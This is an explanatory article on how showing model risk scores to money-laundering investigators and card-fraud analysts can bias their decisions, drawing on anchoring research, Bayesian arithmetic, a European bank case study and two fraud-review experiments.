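# How a visible risk score biases the people who investigate alerts

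## Alerts, risk scores and what counts as bias

Banks, payment firms and public agencies use software that flags transactions, customers or cases for a closer look. Each flagged item is called an alert. An investigator examines the alert and decides what happens to it. Many organisations add a risk score, which is a model's estimate of how likely the alert is to be a real problem, given as a number or a band (low, medium, high). Most alerts are false alarms, so ranking them by score lets staff start with the highest-scoring alerts and spend less time on the rest.

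Investigators can often see the risk score too. Organisations keep a person in the process partly to check the model, and an investigator who only copies the model's answer provides no check. But a good score is also evidence, so an investigator who ignores it loses useful information. Working out whether a team is copying the score or ignoring it requires careful definitions and a little arithmetic.

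### From rule to report

Money laundering means hiding the illegal origin of money, and the law requires banks to look for it. Suppose a café owner in the United States deposits cash four times in eight days, each time between $8,800 and $9,700. US banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid that report split their deposits to stay just under the limit. The FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, publishes a manual for bank examiners. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act) gives the example of a filter for cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000. A rule like that would flag the café's deposits and produce an alert, which would not yet have a risk score.

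Banks differ in what they do next. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes a European bank that passes its transactions through 70 to 100 such rules. For alerts from some of the simpler rules, a random forest (a model that pools the answers of many decision trees) then scores how unusual the activity is from 1 to 100. A capacity planner divides each batch of alerts among the investigators. The bank tried two designs. In one, the software automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, a separate team checked the closures, and investigators could not see the model. In the other, planners and investigators both saw the score. Planners used it to put the riskiest alerts first, and investigators decided whether to close or escalate each alert.

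The investigator reviews the café's account history and what the bank knows about the owner and the business, and perhaps searches the press. She then closes the alert or escalates it, and the recorded outcome is called the alert's disposition. At the European bank, an escalated alert goes to a more senior case team, which may combine several alerts into one case. That team can come across scores even under the first design, because an alert that the software closed has a score in place of an investigator's written reason.

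Under the US manual, the investigator documents her conclusions and may recommend for or against filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), the report a bank sends to the authorities when it suspects laundering. A final decision maker, either one person or a committee, then decides. The bank has 30 calendar days to file after a review finds the activity suspicious, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. A flag from the monitoring system does not start this period, and by the same logic neither does a high score. Whether to show the final decision maker the score is a design choice. If the investigator has also seen it, their two judgments are less independent than they appear.

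Gerlings and Constantiou cite estimates that about 5% of investigations lead to a SAR and that law enforcement investigates about 10% of SARs. At those rates, 1,000 alerts lead to about 50 reports and five criminal investigations. Banks rarely learn how those investigations end, so "reportable" here means that a careful reviewer with the whole file would report the alert, not that anyone committed a crime.

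Banks may also keep few records of the alerts they close without filing a report. The examiners' manual still tells them to document decisions not to file, but according to its header, guidance from October 2025 now takes precedence on this point. *Suspicious Activity Reports*, a JD Supra legal commentary on new guidance from FinCEN (the Treasury bureau that receives the reports), states that neither the Act nor its regulations require such documentation. If a bank doesn't record why it closed alerts, it will find it hard to learn later whether its risk scores caused the closures.

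### Three biases in one alert

Suppose the café's alert reaches the investigator with a score of 91 and the label "high".

Anchoring happens when a number seen beforehand pulls a judgement towards it by more than the number's information warrants. Suppose an investigator who read the file without seeing a score would put the chance of a reportable case at 15%. She would say 50% if she saw a score of 91, and 20% if she saw a score of 30. If the score warrants less influence than that, the excess is anchoring. This can happen even if she reads every page of the file.

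Automation bias is following an automated aid when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the standard names for these two forms, commission errors and omission errors. If the file contains a letter from the town council confirming that the café ran the food stalls at a week-long street fair, which accounts for the cash, and the investigator escalates anyway because the alert is "high", she makes a commission error. If the score is only 6 but three strangers made the deposits, and she closes the alert without noticing them because nothing on the screen flagged them, she makes an omission error.

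Confirmation bias leads a person who already leans one way to look for support, or to read ambiguous facts as support, and to neglect evidence against their view. Our investigator sees the score of 91, searches the press for the owner's name together with "fraud", and never opens the folder with the council's letter. Everything she did read may justify her verdict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, treating anchoring and automation bias as undue reliance on a suggestion, and confirmation bias as selective processing of information.

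Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias can overlap in the same reviewer, and some researchers count anchoring on a machine's output as a kind of automation bias. They still require different tests. To detect anchoring, an experimenter changes the score and keeps the case file the same. Automation bias can be detected only when the score is wrong and the reviewer had the means to know it. Testing for confirmation bias requires a log of what the reviewer opened, in what order, and what she did not open.

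### The wheel and the dice

The idea of anchoring comes from laboratory psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. A 55-point difference between two meaningless numbers therefore produced a 20-point difference between the estimates, a bit over a third as large. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

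*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested experienced professionals on a familiar kind of case. This is a harder test than asking students to guess at UN membership, where they have little at stake and little to go on. *Blind or Biased?*, a review by Englich (2006), describes the procedure. Judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read a realistic file on a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence. Those who had seen nine months gave higher sentences.

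Perhaps some of them did not believe the number was random. In a second experiment, junior lawyers therefore rolled the dice themselves, which were loaded to give three or nine, and wrote the result into their own questionnaires. Although 79% said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, it still affected their sentences. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report a related study in *Anchoring effect*, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered 12 months, a difference that was again roughly a third of the gap between the anchors. In this line of research, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt surer of themselves.

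It is unclear how far these findings apply to risk scores. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average effect (Hedges' g = 0.825), or a gap of about eight-tenths of a standard deviation between compared groups. It also finds evidence of smaller or even null effects when the anchor is a random number, when people have incentives to be accurate, and after training or other interventions against the bias. The dice result is therefore probably not typical. The effect of expertise is also less settled than the courtroom studies suggest. In two preregistered experiments with 567 people, *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* finds that participants the researchers had trained in a perceptual estimation task anchored less than novices.

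Psychologists also do not agree on what causes anchoring. Weber and Röseler (2025) call the effect very robust but say its causes are not yet fully clear. One possible explanation is that when people are given a number, they tend to assume it has some bearing on the answer. This matters for investigators because the assumption is usually correct for a risk score, but not for a number from dice or a wheel of fortune.

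### Why following a score can be right

The number on the wheel carried no information, so any pull it had was an error. A working risk score does carry information, and an investigator who moves towards it may be doing exactly what she should. The question is how far. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives an answer, and it is easiest to use in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

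The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is when an alert is reportable as when it is not. If 5% of alerts are reportable, the odds are 1 to 19. If a high score is four times as likely on a reportable alert as on any other, the likelihood ratio is 4. A high score then raises the odds to 4 to 19, which is 4 chances in 23, or about 17%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are reportable, and the model gives a high score to 40% of those and to 10% of the other 950. Then 20 reportable alerts and 95 harmless ones have a high score, so 17% of the high-scoring alerts are reportable. Among the rest, the rate is a little over 3%. An investigator who is more suspicious of high-scoring alerts than of the others is therefore using the score properly.

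She should also close most of the first group. A label of "high" is easy to misread on an alert that is harmless five times out of six, and so is a score of 91 if it measures unusualness rather than a percentage chance. People are bad at keeping the starting rate in mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants short personality sketches from a pool of engineers and lawyers and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Participants gave almost the same answers whether they believed the pool was 70% engineers or 30%, even for a sketch that contained no useful information. An investigator who forgets the 5% starting rate will overreact to a high score even without anchoring in the strict sense.

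The investigator can make a subtler mistake when she reads the file. The model scored the café high because of four cash deposits just under $10,000. Having already taken the score into account, she opens the file, sees the same deposits and finds them suspicious too. If she treats them as fresh evidence of the same strength, she multiplies the odds by four again, which brings them to 16 to 19 and her belief to about 46%. She has then counted the deposits twice, because the file only repeats what the model had already used. The 46% would be correct if the file held separate evidence as strong as the score, such as a tip from another bank.

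| What the investigator counts | Odds | Chance that the alert is reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| High score, once | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| High score, then the same deposits again | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| High score once, plus the council's letter | 4 to 95 | 4% |

The last row assumes that a letter of that kind is five times as likely to appear on a harmless alert as on a reportable one. The café's alert is then less likely to be reportable than the average alert, despite its high score.

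Double counting is hard to notice because agreement feels like corroboration. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people grow more confident in their predictions when inputs are redundant, although redundant inputs support less accurate predictions than independent ones of the same quality. Real files mix evidence the model has used with evidence it hasn't. The café's deposits are in the model's data and the council's letter almost certainly is not, but the investigator may be unable to tell which of the other items the model has used. Giving her a list of the model's inputs would help with this problem more than a finer-grained score would.

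A score can still be useful when the file contains the same facts, because a model may weigh a long transaction history better than a tired person can. The investigator can reasonably replace her own assessment of the deposits with the model's, but she cannot count both as separate evidence, because they rest on the same deposits.

Following a score is also different from trusting it. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this point about child-welfare hotlines, where staff must consider more than the risk a tool predicts. Similarly, a bank investigator may fully believe that the café's deposits are unusual and still close the alert because she has found out why. How often investigators agree with a score is therefore a poor measure of both bias and trust.

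### Verdict, effort and evidence

A visible score can lead an investigator to a different conclusion from the same reading of the same file. It can also change how much effort the investigator spends. A low score suggests a quick review and a high score a long one, which Gerlings and Constantiou name as a risk at the European bank. Some of this is sensible, since investigators' time is scarce and the score exists to direct it. The danger is that a quick review finds little, so the investigator closes the low-scoring alert and the record appears to confirm the score. If the bank later trains its model on those decisions, the model learns from cases that nobody really examined.

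The last way a score can bias an investigator is by changing which evidence she looks for. A score with a reason attached, such as "repeated cash below the reporting line", directs her to the cash deposits. This may save her an hour of working out what triggered the score, but it may also keep her from the part of the file with the innocent explanation. This matters to US examiners because the FFIEC has them check whether a bank's decision process considers all the available information about the customer.

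An experiment can miss some of the routes by which a visible score biases investigators. If every participant must read the same two-page summary, the score can change little except the verdict. Such an experiment may find no effect, even if an investigator with forty alerts waiting would use the score to choose which files to read properly.

### Measuring the pull

Most of the research relies on two measures. The first, the score effect, is the change in the rate of a given verdict when the displayed score changes but the evidence stays the same. If 30 of 100 investigators escalate the café's file when it carries a high score, and 18 of 100 escalate the identical file when it carries a low one, the score effect is 12 percentage points. The best way to measure it is to assign the displayed score at random.

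Even a perfect reasoner would show a score effect above zero when the score adds information to the file, so the effect alone does not prove bias. It is evidence of error when it is larger than the score's accuracy can justify, or when reviewers know the number is worthless, as the lawyers with the dice did. Experiments that show false scores to people who believe they are real measure how heavily those people rely on scores, but not whether that reliance is unreasonable.

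The other measure needs a first judgement, which the reviewer records before seeing the score. Rosbach and colleagues set out the usual formula, the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (score − first estimate)

If the investigator first estimates 10%, then sees a model score of 50% and settles on 30%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the score, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative value means she moved away from it. The formula only works when the score and her estimates are on the same scale, and it fails when her first estimate equals the score, because the divisor is then zero.

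For well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate, a weight of about 0.5 is a common benchmark for rational use, and people typically give about 0.3. When the reviewer and the model work from the same information, their estimates are not independent. They tend to rise and fall together, so a regression has trouble separating the influence of one from that of the other. The 0.5 benchmark is also harder to justify, because evidence that both have already used, like the café's deposits, should not count twice.

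People also often err in the other direction, as the typical weight of 0.3 shows. Tversky and Kahneman record an older label, "conservatism", for the habit of moving too little on good evidence. When the evidence comes from a model, the usual name is algorithm aversion, which De-Arteaga and colleagues define as a tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. They observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the truth, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where every predictor will sometimes miss. Money-laundering alerts share features of both, because there is a true answer about the café's cash but the bank will seldom learn it. An investigator who has watched a dozen "high" alerts come to nothing may stop looking at the label. With the numbers above, a dozen misses in a row would happen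 about one time in ten even if the score were working exactly as designed.

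## A European bank that showed scores to its money-laundering investigators

Staff at the European bank that tried both designs still paid attention to their model. Gerlings and Constantiou found no algorithm aversion or lack of trust among the bank's investigators or capacity planners, perhaps because the model saved them work and required little effort from them. There was, however, concern that a visible score would bias investigators.

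The two researchers worked with the bank over two years. Gerlings held 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021 with developers, model validators, risk staff and people who handle alerts, and also used meetings, e-mails and chat messages. Constantiou examined the material afterwards as an outsider, looking for patterns an insider might miss.

### Who answers for a closed alert

In the auto-close design, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts before investigators saw them, which cut their workload by about 20%. In the score-shown design, investigators saw the model's rating and made every decision themselves.

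| | Auto-close design | Score-shown design |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Fewer alerts to investigate | Faster reports on the riskiest alerts |
| Who closes a low-scoring alert | The model, within the bank's risk limits | The investigator |
| Record of the closure | The score | The investigator's written reason |
| Who answers for the closure | Developers and data scientists | The investigator |

In the auto-close design, the bank deliberately kept investigators away from the model. A data scientist said the bank wanted it to be "completely invisible to investigators", although investigators had often said they would like to understand it better. Developers and data scientists, not investigators, were responsible for the alerts it closed, and they could consult error statistics and the findings of the team that checked closed alerts.

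The design that showed investigators the scores gave them back the decision to close alerts. It also moved responsibility for that decision from the people who understood the model to investigators, who saw only its output. Investigators did not get the developers' statistics, and a developer doubted they would learn much from them. A capacity planner could not recall any document explaining what a low score meant.

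Auto-closing also had problems. One investigator thought the main risk was having to reinvestigate closed alerts when they turned up again in a larger case. Planners, who are responsible for all alert handling in a country, needed to give auditors reasons for the closures. A data scientist admitted that nobody could really say why the model had closed some alerts and left others open.

Auto-closing also gives investigators a little information, even when they see no scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are reportable and the model closes 200, none of them reportable. The reportable share rises from 5% to a little over 6% in the remaining 800. Investigators can reasonably be slightly more suspicious of every alert they receive, but this gives them no reason to treat one alert differently from another.

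The team that checks the closures is in a weaker position because its members know that every alert they review scored low. They may glance at a file, rely on the same information as the model and approve a mistaken closure. The bank could guard against this by mixing in alerts that the model had left open.

### What investigators and planners said

One investigator had never looked closely at the numbers but knew that alerts had a low, medium or high priority, and said that knowing this "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Since the influence came from the priority level, replacing exact scores with coarser labels would probably not have removed it.

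This could still be good judgement rather than bias. Telling them apart requires knowing how far the label moved the verdict and how accurate the label was, and Gerlings and Constantiou give no figures for either.

Another investigator, who was also a risk specialist, said that the score might suggest the alert had a high chance of being closed, which might help some people decide but might also create "a mental bias". This interpretation treats the score as a forecast of the investigator's own verdict, whereas the bank's model was scoring how unusual the activity was. An investigator who believes a forecast of the verdict can make it come true by following it.

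The planners wanted to keep the score. One of them, on hearing that an interface update might remove it, said "Don't take it away". Working in order of score was meant to get reports to the authorities sooner. But planners also kept asking why some scores were so low, and one feared that investigators would spend time "scratching their heads" over an unexplained high score, which would delay reports.

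### Hide the score or explain it

Gerlings and Constantiou propose that the bank either hide the score from its investigators or add an explanation that points them to the problem with the alert.

Planners can still use the score to set priorities when it is hidden from investigators. But the order of the alerts could reveal it, because an investigator who knows that the riskiest alerts come first will guess that the one at the top of the list scored high. Planners could avoid this by sending out the riskiest batch first and shuffling the alerts within it.

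For the other remedy, the researchers mention LIME, a method that approximates a complex model with a simple one for cases similar to the one being explained, to show which inputs mattered most. Such an explanation should reduce the confusion, though it is less clear that it would reduce bias. It may keep an investigator from counting the café's deposits twice, but it may also make a wrong score more convincing. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that explanations in the investigators' own terms may lessen bias. They did not test this, and they call for experiments.

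Any explanation would also have to fit how investigators think. One investigator said manual review covers more, including where customers live and which shops they use, and guessed that the model looked only at transactions. A data scientist said the explanation the team had ready for auditors would not help investigators.

Gerlings and Constantiou inferred from interviews at one bank that investigators might put less effort into alerts with low scores. They did not time any reviews, log which documents investigators opened, or compare dispositions with the score shown and hidden. Interviews cannot settle whether the score has this effect, because people are poor judges of what influences them, as the lawyers with the loaded dice were. An investigator who reports an influence is more believable than one who denies it, but cannot say how large it is.

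The risk is still worth taking seriously. If it is real, investigators who skim low-scoring alerts and close them are doing roughly what the auto-close design does, at greater cost and with weaker checks. The bank had a team to examine the model's closures, but a hasty closure by an investigator would look like any other human decision, with a written reason.

The bank could not have measured the effect by comparing its two designs. Auto-closing removes the lowest-scoring alerts, so the investigators in that design face a harder set. For a fair test, a bank would have to give investigators the same kinds of alert and choose at random which ones show a score. If investigators report 5% of alerts that show no score, the bank would need about 8,300 alerts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% among alerts that show one. It would need more if it assigned whole teams,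 rather than single alerts, to each condition.

### How well these experts judge without a model

How much a score should influence an investigator depends partly on how well she judges without one. *The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) tested such unaided judgement in 80 bank staff with an average of 6.7 years in anti-money-laundering work, and 75 business postgraduates with no such experience. Everyone read twelve short descriptions of customers and their transactions, drawn from real court cases and shown without a model score. Six of the cases had ended in a conviction for money laundering. Participants said whether each case contained suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction, and how sure they were, from 50% to 100%.

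The experts were right 50.1% of the time and the novices 51.2%, a difference well within chance. On a case-by-case average, the experts answered "yes" in about 66% of the cases that had ended in a conviction and about 66% of those that had not. Because they were equally suspicious of both groups, they were about as accurate as a coin flip.

The experts were also overconfident. Their average confidence was about 69%, 19 points above their accuracy, and the novices were overconfident by almost the same amount. When experts said they were 100% certain, they were right about 65% of the time. Ogbeide and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.297 and the novices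 0.303, so both groups would have scored better by always saying 50%.

These results probably understate how useful the experts are at work. A conviction is a strict standard, because a bank only has to report suspicion, and a case can deserve a report even if the court acquits. Participants also had to judge whether activity *might* lead to a conviction, a wording that encourages a "yes". Half the test cases had guilty verdicts, compared with the one alert in twenty that leads to a report, and participants could not look anything up. These difficulties do less to explain why experts did no better than novices, because both groups faced them.

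If investigators are even close to this weak on their own, an accurate score could help them a great deal, and they would be right to rely on it. But they would also have little independent judgment to correct it with when it was wrong, so keeping a person in the process would be less of a safeguard than it appears.

Workplace habits may add to the score's influence on investigators. For *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024) put five one-question polls to 1,497 practitioners through LinkedIn groups, then interviewed nine experienced ones. One poll asked what most influences the quality of their decisions. Of the 344 people who answered, 54% chose their organisation's policy, 36% chose legislation and 8% chose personal factors. In another poll, 72% of 490 respondents said that recognising standard indicators of money laundering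 was the most useful basis for suspicion.

In the interviews, one expert described being satisfied with a customer check "when you have ticked all the boxes". Ogbeide and colleagues conclude that experts often rely heavily on their employer's framework, partly because they fear repercussions, and that this sometimes weakens their independent judgement. The LinkedIn poll used volunteers rather than a random sample, and it recorded what people believe about their own decisions. Still, a risk score on a bank's own screen looks a lot like bank policy. An investigator who closes a "high" alert has to defend her decision if it goes wrong, but if she escalates it, she can point to the score.

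### Who sees the score in 2025 and 2026

Both of the European bank's designs are still in use or on offer. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, an August 2026 white paper that draws on the experience of banks in the Netherlands, describes models that automatically close rule-based alerts below a chosen threshold. Staff check a random sample of the closed alerts, and people still decide which cases to report. DataRobot, a supplier, describes a system that scores every alert and sends those above a threshold to investigators. SymphonyAI's marketing page *Maximize investigator effectiveness* advertises one product that can both put high-risk alerts first and "auto-hibernate" known false alarms.

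When investigators see a score, they now often see reasons for it too. The Dutch white paper includes a sample display with a model score of 0.97 and the three groups of inputs that contributed most to it. Cash paid in over the last three months accounts for 80% of the score, round amounts for 15% and cash taken out for 3%. The association also says that analysts receive a written explanation with each alert. Gerlings and Constantiou suggested this kind of explanation, but here the score is still visible.

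A score of 0.97 means that the customer is almost certainly laundering money only if the bank has calibrated the score as a probability, but a reader could easily take it that way regardless. Other scores look similar but mean something else. Fintech News Hong Kong reports on a regional bank that rates each customer, rather than each alert, from 0 to 1. *Alert Scoring* (2022), from the supplier Unit21, describes a score from 0 to 100 for fraud staff, produced by a model trained on the client's own past decisions on alerts. That score predicts what colleagues would decide, so an investigator who follows it may repeat the team's old mistakes.

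The explanations can also be one-sided. Google Cloud's *Best practices for your investigation process* advises banks to rank customers by the score from its anti-money-laundering model, and to investigate either as many as staff can handle or everyone above a fixed threshold. It suggests showing investigators the groups of inputs that raised the score most. Inputs can also lower a score, but Google notes that investigators find these hard to use and that some banks do not show them. Suppose the café has paid in similar amounts of cash for ten years, and this steady history lowered its score. An investigator who sees only what raised the score will not learn this from the explanation. Leaving out the inputs that lowered the score is an odd choice when most alerts are false alarms, and it invites confirmation bias.

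Some newer systems explain alerts in prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a model already in use to find money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts. A language model writes a short explanation of each alert for the analysts. In feedback sessions, analysts said that these explanations "provide clear guidance into why an alert is classified as higher risk" and reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. The analysts may have wasted less time working out the score, or they may have done less to check whether it was right, and feedback sessions can't show which.

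*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes a design that goes further. Each alert would show the three inputs that contributed most to its score, a comparison with the account's own past behaviour, and "corroboration" from two other models that look for anomalies. If those models use the same transactions, their agreement is partly the double counting described earlier, but among three models instead of between a model and a person. The bank could paste all of this directly into its report to the authorities, who could then mistake the model's reasons for an investigator's independent findings.

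In other cases, the bank wants investigators to spend more time on alerts with higher scores. Banking Today (2025), a Hong Kong bankers' magazine, describes a bank that trained a model on a year of past alerts and their outcomes. The model scored new alerts by how likely they were to be genuine, and the bank gave more attention to the riskiest. Spending less time on low-scoring alerts is then a policy rather than a bias, and it is reasonable if the bank regularly reviews some of them in full to check for genuine ones the model scored too low.

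Supervisors and bank leaders have noticed the danger of relying too heavily on models. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, requires institutions to be able to explain how they manage bias, drift and over-reliance. In a circular the same month, HKMA (2026) noted that banks with significant operations in Hong Kong had already submitted implementation plans. An HKMA director has said that the supervisor will never accept the excuse that a machine caused a failure in a bank's controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored staff who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

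Neither the Dutch white paper nor Google's guidance reports a comparison between investigators who see the score and investigators who do not. The Dutch paper uses "bias" to mean unfair treatment of groups of customers. Some banks may have run the comparison without publishing it, since the subject is sensitive and, according to Gerlings and Constantiou, this makes it hard for banks to share what they know. Researchers have published such comparisons for fraud analysts, who do similar work but can usually resolve cases more quickly.

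Without such a comparison, a bank can mistake the score's influence for accuracy. The Dutch association recommends tracking precision, the share of a model's alerts that analysts judge genuine. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, and a careful reviewer who could not see the scores would report 17 of them. If investigators report another five because they saw high scores, the measured precision rises from 17% to 22%, even though the model has not changed. The association also recommends that experienced analysts review a sample of alerts a second time. If a bank hid the first verdict from all of these reviewers and the score from a random half of them, it would gradually learn how much seeing the score changes their decisions.

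## Card-fraud analysts with and without the score

Card-fraud teams usually find out whether they were right, because cardholders dispute charges they did not make. Researchers can therefore check analysts' accuracy, which they can seldom do for money laundering. Two experiments did this with the same three professional analysts and payments from the same online retailer. In both, the analysts worked faster when they could see the risk score, but they were less accurate with it in the 2021 experiment and more accurate with it in the 2022 one.

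The retailer's model is a random forest, like the European bank's, and scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The software approves the 82.1% of payments that score below 500 and declines the 3.2% that score above 617. Analysts review the payments in between, plus a few that the retailer's own rules flag. They can look at the addresses, the items ordered, the buyer's device and the history of the card or account. Since the model's predictions are least certain between 500 and 617, analysts mostly see scores that give them little information.

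### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked the analysts to approve or decline past payments from the review band. The analysts saw only the payment data for the first 200 payments, the data and the score for the next 200, and the data, the score and an explanation of the score for the last 900. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the payments were fraudulent.

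When the score appeared, the average time per payment fell from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds and accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. The p-value for the fall in accuracy was 0.08, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the score had no effect. Jesus and colleagues had set their threshold at 10%, so they count the result as significant, but it would not be significant under the more common 5% threshold.

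Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the mix of payments. The published percentages match 33 of 92 frauds caught and 17 false alarms among 108 legitimate payments when the score was hidden. When it was shown, they match 26 of 104 frauds caught and 18 false alarms among 92 legitimate payments. The score-shown sample contained more fraud (53% against 46%), and analysts who approve about three-quarters of all payments make more mistakes when more of them are fraudulent. If both samples had been exactly half fraudulent, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 53%, a drop of 7 points instead of 11.

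The analysts also agreed with each other less. Jesus and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement among several reviewers with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, fell from 0.41 with the score hidden to −0.02 with it shown. A pair of analysts agreed 76.7% of the time with the score hidden and 63.3% with it shown. The second figure is close to chance given how often the analysts approved payments, since two people who each approve 77% of payments at random will agree about 65% of the time.

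This result rests on very few cases. Only about an eighth of the payments, some 25 in each of the first two stages, went to all three analysts. The share on which they were unanimous fell from about 65% to 45%, a difference of roughly five payments. Jesus and colleagues suspect that this shared set was too small.

If the fall in agreement is real, simple anchoring would not explain it, because three people pulled towards the same number should agree more. The analysts may have read middling scores differently. One could take 560 as a warning because it is over halfway up the scale, while another could take it as reassurance because the software did not decline the payment.

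### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. The team included several of the 2021 researchers, and a peer-reviewed version appeared at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2024. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate, and analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. In each stage they reviewed 500 payments they had not seen before, and the researchers measured the money lost through wrong decisions.

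| | 2021, score hidden | 2021, score shown | 2022, score hidden | 2022, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per payment | 59.5 s | 44.6 s | 79.2 s | 51.3 s |
| Accuracy | 62.0% | 51.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Fraud caught | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| False alarms (share of legitimate payments declined) | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Escalated | not offered | not offered | 5.9% | 2.2% |
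| Money lost | not measured | not measured | 9.5% | 8.9% |

Most of the time saved in 2022 probably came from fewer escalations rather than faster decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that each escalation takes ten minutes and added this to the decision time. Escalations fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%, so the time they added to the average review fell from about 35 seconds to 13. That accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The time analysts spent on their own decisions fell only from about 44 seconds to 38. The 2021 experiment had no escalations, so its 15-second drop is better evidence that the score itself speeds up a review.

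The rise in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but with or without the score, the analysts were less accurate than someone who approved every payment would have been. With 15% fraud, that person would be right about 85% of the time and catch no fraud. The analysts also approved more payments when they saw the score (80.8%) than when they did not (71.7%), and more approvals tend to raise accuracy in a sample that is mostly legitimate.

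However, the analysts do seem to have chosen well which extra payments to approve. They declined about a quarter fewer payments when they could see the score. If they had dropped those declines at random, the share of fraud they caught would have fallen from 48.6% to about 37%, but it stayed at 49%. This result is uncertain because each stage included only about 75 frauds (15% of 500 payments), so the margin of error on the change in fraud caught is about 13 points either way.

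The score also made the analysts more confident. With the score, they said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time, up from 12% without it, and they escalated fewer than half as many payments. Fewer escalations save money if the analysts have good reason to be sure. But only escalated payments reach a senior analyst, who can contact the customer. If a score has the same effect on a money-laundering investigator, she may close an alert she would otherwise have passed to the case team.

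### Counting the money

Accuracy treats every mistake alike, but a retailer loses more from some mistakes than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used a measure they call percent dollar regret:

money lost = expected losses from wrong decisions ÷ the most the retailer could have earned from the same payments

Suppose a customer places a legitimate order for $100. The researchers estimated that such a customer will spend another $300, three times the order's value, over the following years, so approving the order is worth $400. If the analyst declines it, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 of later business. The expected loss is $50 + $30 = $80.

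Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300 under the same assumptions. The retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and pays a surcharge, and it may also attract more fraud and face penalties from card processors. Declining a fraudulent order costs nothing. Escalated payments count as correct decisions in this measure, on the assumption that the senior analyst gets them right.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 such orders, of which 15 are fraudulent. The most the retailer could earn is 85 × $400 = $34,000. Approving everything would lose 15 × $300 = $4,500, or about 13% of that. The analysts lost 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, so they appear to be worth having even though they were less accurate than approving everything would have been.

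The difference between 9.5% and 8.9% was not statistically significant, even when the researchers tried other plausible values for inputs such as the cost of a missed fraud and the chance of losing a customer. This is because the score mainly reduced false alarms, which cost less than missed frauds. In the example, cutting false alarms from 18.7% to 12% saves about six legitimate orders and roughly $460. Missing two more frauds would cost $600, which is more than the saving.

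The score may still have affected the retailer's losses. Orders vary in value, and a few expensive mistakes can hide a modest improvement. The researchers calculated how large an effect on decision time their experiment could reliably detect, but they did not do the same for money. A saving of 0.6 points would matter to a large retailer, but 500 payments in each stage were too few to tell whether it was real.

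### Why the experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the experiments' designs. The balanced sample lowered the 2021 accuracy figures. With the score hidden, analysts were about equally accurate in both experiments after adjusting for the share of fraud in the sample. At 15% fraud, the 2021 rates of fraud caught and false alarms would give an accuracy of 77.0%, compared with the 76.6% found in 2022.

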